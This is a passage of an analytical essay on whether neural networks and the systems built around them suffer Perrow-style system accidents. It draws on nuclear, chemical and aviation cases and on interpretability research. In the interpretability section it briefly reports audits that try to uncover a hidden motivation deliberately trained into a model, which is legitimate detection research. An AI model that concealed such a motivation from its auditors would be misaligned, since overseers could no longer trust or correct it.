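# Are Deep Neural Networks Prone to Normal Accidents? Opacity, Interactive Complexity and Tight Coupling

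## Background: system accidents and neural networks

A deep neural network is a computer program that computes its answers from millions or billions of numbers. An automatic procedure adjusts these numbers until the answers are good, and even the people who build a network usually cannot explain why it gives a particular answer. The American sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accidents" for accidents in which several small failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. Are deep neural networks, and the systems built around them, prone to such accidents?

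Perrow came to the idea through the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the accident and published an article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). His book *Normal Accidents* (1984, new edition 1999) extended the argument to chemical plants, aircraft, ships and dams.

### Three Mile Island

The plant moved heat through two loops of water. In the primary loop, water under high pressure ran through the radioactive core and carried heat to the steam generators, where it boiled the water in the secondary loop. The steam then drove a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which held both water and steam, kept the primary loop at a steady pressure. A relief valve on top of the tank could let steam out if the pressure rose too high.

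At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. According to an Ohio University course review of *Normal Accidents*, the likely trigger was a leak of perhaps a cup of water from a purifier, which caused a false control signal. The turbine shut down. Emergency feedwater pumps started as designed, but the valves on their pipes were closed, most likely because a maintenance crew had left them that way two days earlier. A repair tag hung over one of the two warning lights, and nobody noticed the closed valves for eight minutes.

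Meanwhile the primary loop was heating up. Its pressure rose, the relief valve opened, and control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. A stopped reactor still needs cooling, because its fission products give off heat as they decay. Thirteen seconds into the accident the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. The control room indicator showed it as closed. The plant had added that indicator after an earlier failure of the same valve, but it showed only the command sent to the valve, not its position. Operators could in principle have checked the temperature of the drain pipe below, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and they had got used to high readings there.

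From then on the operators misunderstood the plant's condition. Cooling water was escaping through the valve. As the pressure dropped, water in the core turned to steam, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the total amount of water fell. No instrument measured the level in the core because, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators' training had taught them not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without a cushion of steam a shock in the water can break pipes. So they cut back the emergency injection that would have kept the core covered. The valve stayed open for two hours and twenty-two minutes, until someone closed a backup valve behind it. More than half of the core melted. Very little radioactivity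 escaped, and the NRC reports no detectable effect on anyone's health.

In a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow counted four failures here and judged that the staff would easily have handled any one of them alone. The record mostly supports him. The purifiers had already tripped the plant twice. An operator opened the closed valves within moments of noticing them, and by most accounts their closure had little effect on the outcome beyond adding to the confusion. A lamp that shows the command sent to a valve instead of the valve's position is harmless as long as the valve works.

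In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which provides something close to a controlled comparison. The operators made the same mistake of cutting back the injection. But Davis-Besse was running at about nine per cent of capacity, so they had time to find the valve and bypass it before the core was damaged.

Davis-Besse also poses a problem for Perrow, because it led someone to anticipate the interaction before Three Mile Island. An engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, investigated the incident and wrote a memo urging that other plants be warned, but the memo was still circulating inside the company when Three Mile Island failed. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had separately described the whole mechanism in writing in 1977. Perrow replies that such warnings stand out only in hindsight, since utilities were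 sending the regulator some 2,000 event reports a year, and that a memo helps only operators who already know which kind of accident they are in. This reasonably explains why the warnings failed, but anyone using the definition still has to decide whose anticipation counts. On the strictest reading, Three Mile Island, Perrow's own leading case, would not qualify.

### Perrow's terms

A *system accident*, or *normal accident*, is the "unanticipated interaction of multiple failures", according to *Normal Accidents* as quoted in a 1985 review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*. The 1981 article's definition was looser and allowed a single initial failure if it led to events nobody had imagined. The book's stricter wording is the one in general use. A *component failure accident* is caused by one failure, or by a chain of failures that people could have foreseen. These accidents are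 far more common and include some of the worst disasters on record. Perrow excluded the *Challenger* space shuttle, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill from his theory because in each of them designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes.

The distinction matters in practice because the usual methods of safety analysis suit only component failures. As SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, notes in *Organisational Accidents and Resilience Organisations*, a standard analysis takes one component at a time and lists the ways it can fail. There are too many combinations of failures to analyse this way. An operator at Three Mile Island estimated that the plant had one or two thousand valves. With a thousand valves, there are 1,000 ways for one to be in the wrong position, 499,500 ways for two, and about 41 billion ways for four. Nearly all of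 those combinations are harmless, but no one can check them all to find the few that are not.

Two properties determine how prone a system is to system accidents. The first is *interactive complexity*, the degree to which its parts can affect each other in unplanned, unfamiliar or hidden ways. Perrow called it "a characteristic of a system, not a part or an operator". *Linear* interactions, by contrast, follow the expected sequence or are at least easy to see. A crane dropping its load on a boiler is not part of any production plan, but the interaction is linear because the crane operator knows exactly what will follow. Interactive complexity has little to do with a system's size or sophistication. It is a matter of degree, since the great majority of interactions are linear even in the most complex systems.

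*Tight coupling* is the absence of slack, delay or substitutes between parts, so that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. HiddenCove's *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes Perrow's shorter definition, "no slack or buffer or give between two items". Three Mile Island was an unusually clear example. The steam generators in its reactor design could boil dry two or three minutes after losing their water supply, compared with fifteen or thirty minutes in other manufacturers' designs.

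Perrow drew the two properties as the axes of a chart and placed industries and institutions on it. Four of his examples mark out its quarters:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam gives way, people understand what is happening but can't stop it, so a dam has component failure accidents. A fault halfway down an assembly line will not combine in a surprising way with a fault near the end. Universities have many unexpected interactions, but a dean can find a substitute for an absent teacher, and a committee can postpone or reverse a bad decision. Only the nuclear plant is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Complexity produces interactions that confuse the operators, and tight coupling leaves them too little time to work out what is happening.

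Perrow's chart has no units, and he placed systems on it by judgement. One of the standing objections SINTEF lists is that interactive complexity and tight coupling are too vague to test, which is a reason for caution in adding a new technology to the chart.

The word "normal" has caused much confusion. Perrow meant that such accidents are inherent in a system with both properties, and said the term is "not a statement of frequency". He compared them to death: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He was less careful in his 1981 article, where he called normal accidents "infrequent, but far from rare" and expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years. In the later book, he called system accidents "uncommon, even rare". This later claim is harder to refute, because a few years without such accidents are very weak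 evidence against it.

### What a neural network is

Perrow thought system accidents were especially likely in systems that transform their material, as a chemical reaction does, where people often know what works without knowing why. People who train neural networks are often in the same position.

A network is a long calculation arranged in *layers*. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies them by its own stored numbers, called *weights*, adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple fixed function. In symbols, layer $l$ turns the list $h_{l-1}$ into

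$$h_l = f(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l)$$

where $W_l$ is the table of weights, $b_l$ is a list of adjustable constants (usually counted among the weights as well) and $f$ is the fixed function, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero. The function $f$ has to bend the line somewhere. If it did not, any stack of layers would collapse into a single multiplication, and depth would add nothing. A layer with 1,000 numbers coming in and 1,000 going out has a million entries in $W_l$. Language models use more elaborate layers and billions of weights, but the ingredients are much the same. One run through all the layers, from input to output, is a *forward pass*.

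Nobody chooses the weights one by one. They start out random, and training adjusts them. The training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (this measure is the *loss*, $L$), and calculates for every weight $w$ whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each weight slightly in the helpful direction:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

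The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This procedure is called *gradient descent*, and training a large model takes many such steps, each of which can change every weight at once. Engineers choose the data, the loss, the arrangement of layers and the step size, but they have to discover afterwards, if they can, what the individual weights do. Networks are therefore *opaque*, in the sense that people can read every number in one and still be unable to explain its output.

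A language model applies this machinery to text, represented as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass produces a probability for every token that might come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 passes, and each chosen token becomes part of the input to all later passes. A wrong token early on stays in the text unless something outside the network removes it.

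### Three things called "the system"

Perrow's theory is about systems, and in AI the word can refer to at least three things. One is *the network*, the trained model that computes an output from an input. Another is *the training process*, which uses data and rewards to set the weights, often over weeks and on many machines, with engineers watching the loss. The widest is *the deployed system*, which includes the network and the software, tools, other models, people and organisations around it. A fault is any small departure from what someone intended. In the network it might be a corrupted weight, in the training process a batch of bad examples or a mistaken setting, and in the deployed system a wrong intermediate answer that another program uses as if it were correct.

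Writers on AI have not always distinguished properties of the network from properties of the system around it. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Matthijs Maas argued in 2018 that AI systems are prone to normal accidents because of their complexity and opacity, the speed of their interactions, the competing objectives of their designers, and competitive races between developers. That list combines a property of the network, such as opacity, with a property of the industry, the race between developers. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) treats AI as one component of a larger system. As that component becomes more complex and its role broadens, operators can comprehend less of the whole system, and normal accidents become more common. Both arguments are subject to the caution in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that applying Perrow's theory to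 a particular deployment requires an account of the interactions in it.

Of the three, the deployed system most closely matches what Perrow studied. He classified failures by whether they begin in design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, or the environment. A network alone has no procedures or operators, so in his scheme it would be a piece of equipment, more like the relief valve than the plant. Suppose one company uses a network to draft letters, which a clerk reads before posting, and another connects the same network to a program that places stock exchange orders within milliseconds. The network is equally opaque in both cases, but a person has time to catch a mistake only in the first.

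## The argument that neural networks are transformation processes

In fabrication or assembly, workers shape and join parts that keep their identity, such as a door bolted to a car. In a *transformation process*, such as a chemical reaction, the material itself changes. Perrow thought that "small beginnings all too often cause great events" in transformation processes. He wrote that in many of them "we generally know what works, but sometimes do not know why", and that small failures "propagate" through them unexpectedly.

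The Ohio University review of *Normal Accidents* adds turbulent flow as a second example. Nobody can see what is going on inside a reaction or a turbulent stream, so people may get such a process to work by trial and error without fully understanding it. Bridge builders have accidents too, but they usually have a better chance of learning from them.

In this passage, Perrow attributes the spread of small failures to complexity and tight coupling. He often found ignorance in the same systems, but he did not say that it causes accidents on its own. Showing that nobody understands neural networks is therefore not enough to apply the passage to them.

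### The reformer

Perrow's best example of missing knowledge comes from an ammonia plant. The plant's reformer was a furnace in which natural gas and steam reacted inside tubes while burners heated the tubes from outside. The exhaust then flowed through a *convection section*, which recovered leftover heat. Perrow quotes at length a plant engineer's account of how the equipment failed one December.

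During start-up the operators had to lower the pressure of the fuel gas. They judged the effect by the temperature of the gas leaving the reformer, because the procedure assumed that less fuel pressure always meant a lower temperature. That was true only while the burners had enough air. In simplified form, the heat released in the furnace is

$$Q = k \cdot \min\left(F, \frac{A}{r}\right)$$

where $F$ is the flow of fuel, $A$ the flow of air, $r$ the air needed to burn one unit of fuel and $k$ the heat from each unit burned. As long as $F$ is below $A/r$, cutting the fuel cuts the heat. Above that point the surplus fuel leaves the furnace unburned, so an operator can remove some of it and see no change in the temperature. The surplus went into the convection section, where it could burn late. Someone who watched only the exit temperature could easily misjudge how far to turn the fuel down.

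Air louvers had also stuck, the design had problems with fan speed and with extra heat from the zinc oxide that removed sulphur, and the auxiliary boiler affected the process unexpectedly. The engineer blamed a lack of operating experience and an incomplete diagnosis, and believed the failure would not have happened if the staff had known in time what they knew afterwards. He also feared that the knowledge would fade as people left, and thought a process needing "superhuman operators" should be modified. Another engineer, commenting on his paper, said that staff struggled to control the older plants too.

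The operators were following a rule that worked only in the range they knew, and they had no way to tell when they had left that range. But the rule was one of several problems, and it is unclear from the engineer's account how much damage it would have done if the louvers hadn't stuck.

### The argument in five steps

The argument about neural networks is scattered over several authors. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion:

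1. People do not understand well why neural networks work.
2. A system whose workings people do not understand is interactively complex.
3. Neural networks are tightly coupled.
4. Systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled have system accidents.
5. So neural networks will have system accidents.

The conclusion follows only if "neural networks" means the same thing throughout the argument. The premise about poor understanding most obviously applies to the trained network, while the premise about tight coupling most obviously applies to certain deployed systems, such as automated trading. If each premise is about a different thing, the conclusion doesn't follow for either. One could repair the argument by claiming that an opaque network makes the whole deployed system interactively complex, but that claim needs its own evidence.

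Few dispute the first premise. *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024) describes the field as still in its alchemy stage, in which researchers keep the designs that work, often make ad hoc choices, and have no agreed general theory. The comparison was already contentious. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes the machine learning researcher Ali Rahimi, who said that alchemy was fine for photo sharing but not for systems that govern health care. It also quotes Yann LeCun of Facebook, who replied that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers have almost always built things before understanding them, as when the steam engine came before thermodynamics. *Physics-based Deep Learning* (2021) compares networks to the numerical methods of about 1950, whose instabilities worried mathematicians then but which are now routine tools.

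According to these replies, the understanding is incomplete but should improve. That may well be right, but it doesn't settle how safe the machines are in the meantime. Perrow himself suspected that many production processes had started out complex and tightly coupled and had become less so with experience, and he gave air traffic control as an example.

The argument depends most on its second premise, that opaque systems are interactively complex, but supports it least. Interactive complexity covers interactions that are hidden or unfamiliar, so on one reading the premise is true by definition. That reading is largely uninformative, because hidden interactions between a network's weights are a normal part of how it computes a correct answer. On the other reading, the premise is a factual claim that systems people cannot explain also have more unplanned interactions between *faults*. The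 argument needs this second claim, and opacity alone does not establish it.

The fourth premise is Perrow's theory. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) restates it for AI and adds that such systems are susceptible to accidents even when each component appears to work as intended. Critics doubt that these accidents are as unavoidable as Perrow thought. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, for instance, argues that engineers can prevent whole classes of accident without predicting every cause.

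A system with both properties can also fail in an ordinary way. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a Patriot air defence system failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, near the end of the Gulf War, because its software tracked targets less precisely the longer it ran. The system was complex and tightly coupled, but specialists knew about the error and had already written a correction. They gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer for so long without restarting it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies Perrow's idea of "normal" failure to AI, suggests that designers who foresee a failure will probably design it out, but the Dhahran failure happened even though people had foreseen it.

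### What each author means by an AI system

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, made the most detailed case, claiming that emerging AI systems meet all the relevant criteria for normal accidents. He counted the sensors, algorithms and human operators together as one system. His evidence for complexity was partly the opacity of learned networks and partly ordinary software bugs, which past studies estimated at 15 to 50 per thousand lines of code. He also wrote that nobody can formally prove how such networks will behave, but this is too strong, since researchers have proved narrow properties of small networks.

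Maas's more interesting point about opacity was that operators of some AI applications may not know what a near miss looks like, and so may get few usable warnings. By contrast, the stuck valve at Davis-Besse gave the nuclear industry a warning that at least one engineer understood. Maas also called it a common-mode failure when staff can't tell whether an error came from a sensor, biased training data or a hostile input. Perrow used the term more strictly, for cases where a single component serves several functions and disturbs them all when it fails.

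He based his argument for tight coupling on speed. AI systems in financial markets, in cyberspace or on a battlefield can act faster than a supervisor can intervene, and arguably faster than trouble spreads in a reactor. Extra safeguards may not help, because monitoring software and automatic cut-outs add parts that can fail without anyone noticing or react in unexpected ways.

But Maas limited the claim. An algorithm that advises on prison sentences may be badly biased, but the organisations that act on its advice are slow, which gives people time to check it for errors. In health care and transport, everyone involved has an interest in safety and so a reason to share lessons. He also thought AI was more flexible than a nuclear power plant, so regulators could look for ways to loosen the coupling, reduce the opacity or encourage a variety of designs. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*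 draws similar remedies from his work, including limits on autonomy and on the speed of interactions.

The sentencing exception is important to the five-step argument because, if slow systems are largely exempt from normal accidents however opaque they are, a system's susceptibility depends on its coupling. The conclusion then applies to some deployed systems, not to neural networks as a class.

Alan Chan, who wrote a 2021 workshop paper on normal accidents and AI systems, also looks beyond the network. According to Reason's *Be Like Pixar, Not NASA*, he thinks AI tends to make the systems it is used in more complex and more tightly coupled, and that the risk is greatest when the organisation around it is already both. Designers choose which features of the world an AI system receives, and may discover only after an accident that they left out an important one. This is a sound point, and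 it recalls the missing water-level instrument at Three Mile Island. But it has little to do with opacity, since a three-line formula that anyone can read would have the same gap if its author left out the same feature.

The magazine article also quotes John Sviokla, who has a doctorate in management information systems. He regards an opaque system as "de facto tightly coupled" because a user can only accept or reject what it produces. This is a mistake on Perrow's definition, because the ability to reject an answer and the time to do so are slack. The clerk who reads a network's draft letters before posting them has both, however opaque the network is.

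Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, come closest to an argument about the network itself. Their example is machine translation. Older programs worked in stages: one labelled the parts of speech, another translated the words, and another produced the right grammatical forms. Developers checked each stage and could stop an error from going further. A single network now does the whole job without those checkpoints. Bianchi et al. count this as complexity, but losing the places to stop an error is at least as much a matter of coupling. They also mention the 175 billion parameters of the language model GPT-3, which is weak evidence because Perrow did not equate complexity with size.

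They acknowledged that AI models were "not tightly coupled" at the time. Few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected this to change, and gave the example of a language model connected to the brakes and steering of a self-driving car. They suggested that a screen asking the driver to confirm each operation would loosen the coupling. Their claim that a normal accident was only a matter of time was therefore a forecast about systems that mostly did not exist yet. The forecast looked better by 2025, when *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* listed "Strong Coupling" between AI agents as a risk in its own right and *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* argued that groups of language models can fail even if each model behaves perfectly on its own.

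Bianchi and colleagues use Perrow's term loosely, which makes the forecast harder to check. They present Chernobyl as confirming his theory, although he excluded it. They also connect his framework to cases in which children ordered toys through a voice assistant without their parents noticing, but a designer could easily have foreseen this.

Robert Williams and Roman Yampolskiy turned the theory into a scoring method in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. An analyst picks something the AI can affect, such as a valve or a bank account, and rates how tightly the AI is coupled to its surroundings and how complex the interactions are. The risk of a system accident is "catastrophic" if the coupling is tight and the interactions are complex, and low if the coupling is loose and the interactions are linear. Separate scores record how soon the AI's output takes effect, how often a person checks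 on it, how easily an operator can correct a failure, and how observable the system's internal state is, on a scale from 0 (a complete black box) to 5.

Opacity is thus one score among several, and it does not enter the calculation of system accident risk. The authors' worked example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which gets a middling 3 for observability but a full 5 for correctability, because the owner can always replace it or clean the floor by hand. They estimated that its movements could cause at most a few hundred dollars of damage. A similar robot then got tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free, and the authors acknowledge in a footnote that this was worse than they had thought possible.

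They also concede that complexity is "ultimately subjective", since a process that baffles a beginner may look linear to an experienced operator. This gives the second premise some support, because it makes complexity partly a matter of ignorance. But it also makes the conclusion temporary, because complexity that depends on what the operators know will fall as they learn.

### The version from complexity science

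An argument from complexity theory reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Perrow. A *complex adaptive system* has many interacting components that adjust to each other and to their surroundings, as in an ecosystem or a financial market. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) finds that AI increasingly shows the typical features of such systems: effects out of proportion to their causes, feedback loops, cascades, and rare but extreme outcomes. It recommends that policymakers borrow from climate policy and public health.

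In this argument, a neural network's components are its weights and layers. They adapt together during training, so a developer who corrects one behaviour may unintentionally change another. Networks often learn several copies of the same function, which makes it harder to find the part responsible for a behaviour. Ordinary engineering relies on separate modules and planned backups, but engineers can't easily identify either in a network.

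This version needs no initial breakdown, because the problem is that people cannot steer the system even when every part is working. It fits the training process well, because the weights adapt to each other there, and it fits a deployed system in which users and other programs respond to the network's output. It fits a finished network less well, since the weights normally stay fixed while the network is in use. The argument also risks being circular, because if "complex" just means hard to understand and control, then complex systems are hard to control by definition.

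### How far a network resembles a chemical reactor

Neural networks resemble transformation processes in some respects. Developers tune them largely by trial and error, as the early designers of chemical processes did. The inputs also lose their identity. In the simple network described earlier, every number that leaves the first layer can depend on every number that entered it, so an inspector could not pick out an original input at a later stage, as they could a car door on an assembly line.

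Training is even closer to a reaction. A mislabelled example shifts many weights slightly, and every later step starts from the shifted weights. Engineers can delete the example from the data afterwards, but to remove its influence exactly, they generally have to retrain from a copy of the network saved before the example was used.

Developers judge a network by its score on test examples, which is a good guide as long as the network receives similar inputs in use. But a model that works in one setting may fail in another, a limitation Bianchi and colleagues call "incompleteness". A high test score gives developers no warning of such a change, just as the misleading exit temperature gave the reformer's operators none.

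The differences are at least as important. Engineers can record every number a network computes, whereas nobody at Three Mile Island could read the water level in the core. Being able to record these numbers removes one way interactions can stay hidden, which weakens the second premise. But the numbers have no labels to show what they represent. A network with 100 layers of 1,000 numbers each produces 100,000 numbers for each token, or 50 million for an answer of 500 tokens. Researchers have learned to interpret some of them, but recording the rest falls far short of explaining them.

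Engineers can also rerun a network and get an identical result, if they keep the weights, the input and the random choices the same and make the hardware add numbers in the same order. They can then change one thing at a time and see what difference it makes. The staff of the ammonia plant could not repeat their accident with the louvers unstuck. For the network itself, the ability to rerun it is probably the biggest weakness in the analogy, because it gives people an easy way to find unplanned interactions, and so bears on the first two premises. It helps much less with a deployed system, because rerunning the network does not bring back the customers, market prices and other programs as they were on the day.

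The main problem with the third premise is that a computation can be paused. A nuclear reactor goes on producing heat after the operators have shut it down, and a chemical reaction may be almost instantaneous, but a language model paused between two tokens stays in the same state. Any tight coupling has to come from what the network is connected to, such as a car or a market that keeps moving while the network is paused.

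Easily made copies of a model loosen the coupling in one way, because a second machine can take over when the first breaks down. They don't protect against a flaw in the weights, since an identical copy given the same input will make the same mistake, and they spread the flaw to everyone who uses the model. Bianchi and colleagues regard this easy availability as a danger that Perrow's framework does not cover, because the possible points of failure are all over the world instead of in one plant.

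None of the premises depends on whether networks can explode. Because they do not, an accident in one does less harm, but only until someone connects the network to something dangerous. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* rates computers as low-energy systems and some chemical plants as high-energy ones, and then considers an AI that controls a chemical plant. The AI's output is a signal in a computer, but it is also the movement of a valve and a change in the reaction downstream.

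A less obvious difference is in what counts as a failed part. A valve fails when it sticks, but a network can carry out every multiplication correctly and still give a wrong answer. A system accident requires at least two failures. These are easy to identify in a deployed system, where, for example, the network gives a wrong answer and someone has switched off the program that should have caught it. Applying the fourth premise to the network alone requires saying what its separate failures would be, such as two corrupted weights or two bad training examples, and then showing that they do more damage together than anyone would expect from each alone.

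## Does not understanding a system make it accident-prone?

People know every arithmetic step in a neural network but usually cannot explain its answers. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency that help describe this gap. *Run transparency* is knowledge of a program as it actually ran on one occasion, including its hardware and input data. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out an algorithm. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm itself, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Engineers who record a network's numbers have plenty of run transparency but little functional transparency. Code that people wrote line by line can also lack functional transparency. In some climate models, programmers have added so many ad hoc local fixes that the original algorithm no longer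 describes the whole program.

### What researchers could explain by the end of 2026

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to recover the missing rules from a network's internal numbers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. The model answers "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised the pairing of Dallas with Austin.

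To find out, the researchers built a *replacement model*, which imitates much of the original using 30 million *features*, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then drew an *attribution graph* showing which features influenced which. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour Austin. A shortcut also led directly from Dallas to Austin. To check the result, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento.

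That is a causal explanation, but the method doesn't always produce one. Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even their successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model also reuses the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, so the method doesn't explain those patterns.

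OpenAI tried training networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of the weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest networks. For each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, they removed every part of the network that the task did not need. The remaining *circuit* was about 16 times smaller than the one in an ordinary network with a similar training loss. They worked out three of the circuits by hand, and each took roughly a day's work.

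One of these circuits determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. In simplified form, the signal is

$$s = \frac{b}{n}$$

where $b$ is the number of opening brackets and $n$ the number of tokens. Two brackets give a signal of 0.2 after ten tokens but only 0.02 after a hundred. The researchers reasoned that a long enough list would make the network forget the outer bracket, in effect, and it did. The same trick worked on ordinary networks of similar ability.

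This is the best evidence here that understanding can prevent accidents, because explaining the mechanism led people to a failure they could then test for. But sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary networks of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues consider the method infeasible for the most capable models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse networks can be understood individually, which is not true of ordinary networks.

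A newer method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), produces explanations in plain English. The researchers trained one copy of a language model to describe another copy's internal numbers in words, and a third copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description. A description scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original numbers. The method helped researchers investigate a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The idea that the user was really a Russian speaker appeared repeatedly in the descriptions. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

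*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, also reports how often automated auditors found a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. They succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the new tool and less than 3 per cent without it. This is a large improvement, but auditors using the tool still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts.

The descriptions can also be wrong, and sometimes mention things that are nowhere in the text. A good reconstruction doesn't rule this out. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that it proves only that the description contains enough to regenerate the numbers. A description can also identify a set of numbers without accurately describing what they represent. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test by a researcher named Chalnev in which descriptions were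 matched to the right set of numbers from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, although much simpler classifiers were better at extracting information from the same numbers.

For preventing accidents, the most useful explanations would let people predict what a network will do in a new situation, but the results here are weaker. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) cites a finding that several explanation tools, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The paper also reports that longer training kept improving the reconstructions while performance on some of its tests got worse.

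Barez, Wu and colleagues surveyed the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) and concluded that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do and are hard to apply to the largest ones. Even explanations of small networks may later prove incomplete. For networks trained on a well-defined algebra problem, one team published an explanation in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete, and a third showed in 2025 that both teams' explanations were incomplete.

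The first premise of the five-step argument therefore still holds, though people now understand some pieces of large networks well. The second premise, that poorly understood systems are interactively complex, does not have similar support. Barez and colleagues write that many researchers assume understanding a model makes it safer, but that this assumption is "largely untested".

### Opacity without complexity

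Not understanding how a system works makes its interactions harder to foresee, but it doesn't create them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. It reduced fever and pain quite dependably during that time, because trials and experience can establish a safe dose without any theory of the mechanism. Vane's discovery didn't make aspirin less likely to interact with other drugs, but it helped doctors anticipate the interactions. Once they know that aspirin interferes with clotting, they can expect trouble if a patient also takes a blood thinner.

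Perrow's own chart supports the view that a poorly understood system need not be accident-prone. *Accidents, Normal* puts some continuous processing, such as the manufacture of drugs and bread, on the linear side, although both transform their material. Bakers made good bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. "Limited understanding" is only one of the eight traits of complex systems on Perrow's list, and most of the others concern how the parts are connected.

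The opposite case is a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Physicists know its equations exactly, and anyone can see both of its parts and the joint between them. Yet when it swings widely, nobody can predict its position for long. A small error $\delta_0$ in measuring the starting position grows roughly as

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate of growth. If measurements become a thousand times more precise, the prediction stays good for only $\ln(1000)/\lambda$, or about $6.9/\lambda$, longer. The pendulum is not opaque, and its two parts have no hidden connection. So understanding a system does not guarantee that people can predict it, and failing to predict it does not show that it is interactively complex in Perrow's sense.

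Three Mile Island is a harder case. Engineers understood valves, pumps and indicator lamps well but were surprised by the combination. They also lacked some knowledge of the process itself. According to Perrow, the designers had not imagined that pockets of steam could give misleading readings, or that the zirconium in the core could react with water. This ignorance contributed to the accident, along with a stuck valve, a misleading lamp and closed pipes.

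Opacity and interactive complexity might still tend to occur together because they have a common cause. If each part of a network does many jobs, the network is hard to explain, and a fault in one part may also disturb several others. Opacity would then be a symptom of complexity. Researchers could test this by damaging pairs of weights in a sparse network and in an ordinary one of equal ability, then checking whether the ordinary network loses more performance than expected from damaging each weight alone. Gao and colleagues found smaller circuits in sparse networks, which makes such a difference plausible, but circuit size doesn't measure how faults combine.

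### Downer's epistemic accidents

Even if opacity does not by itself lead to Perrow's kind of accident, it may lead to another kind. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist Downer (2010) argued that some accidents are unavoidable even when no failures interact, because engineers must rely on beliefs that may be false. His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243.

On 28 April 1988 the flight, a Boeing 737, was travelling between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage tore away, leaving passengers in the front rows exposed to the open air. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, died, and 65 of the 95 people on board were injured. The pilots still had control and landed the plane.

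Boeing had designed the fuselage so that a tear would stop early. Metal straps divided the skin into small panels, and a crack that reached a strap was supposed to change direction, so that the skin flapped open and released the pressure safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Engineers tested it by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number it was designed for, and found no major cracks.

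Unlike the test fuselage, Flight 243's plane was nineteen years old, and the glue between its overlapping sheets of metal had not bonded properly. Salt water got into the gaps and corroded the metal. The corrosion put stress on the rivets, and tiny cracks formed around a whole row of rivet holes. Engineers knew about such cracks but believed that none could grow from undetectable to 40 inches between two inspections. But many small cracks joined almost at once into one too long for the straps to stop.

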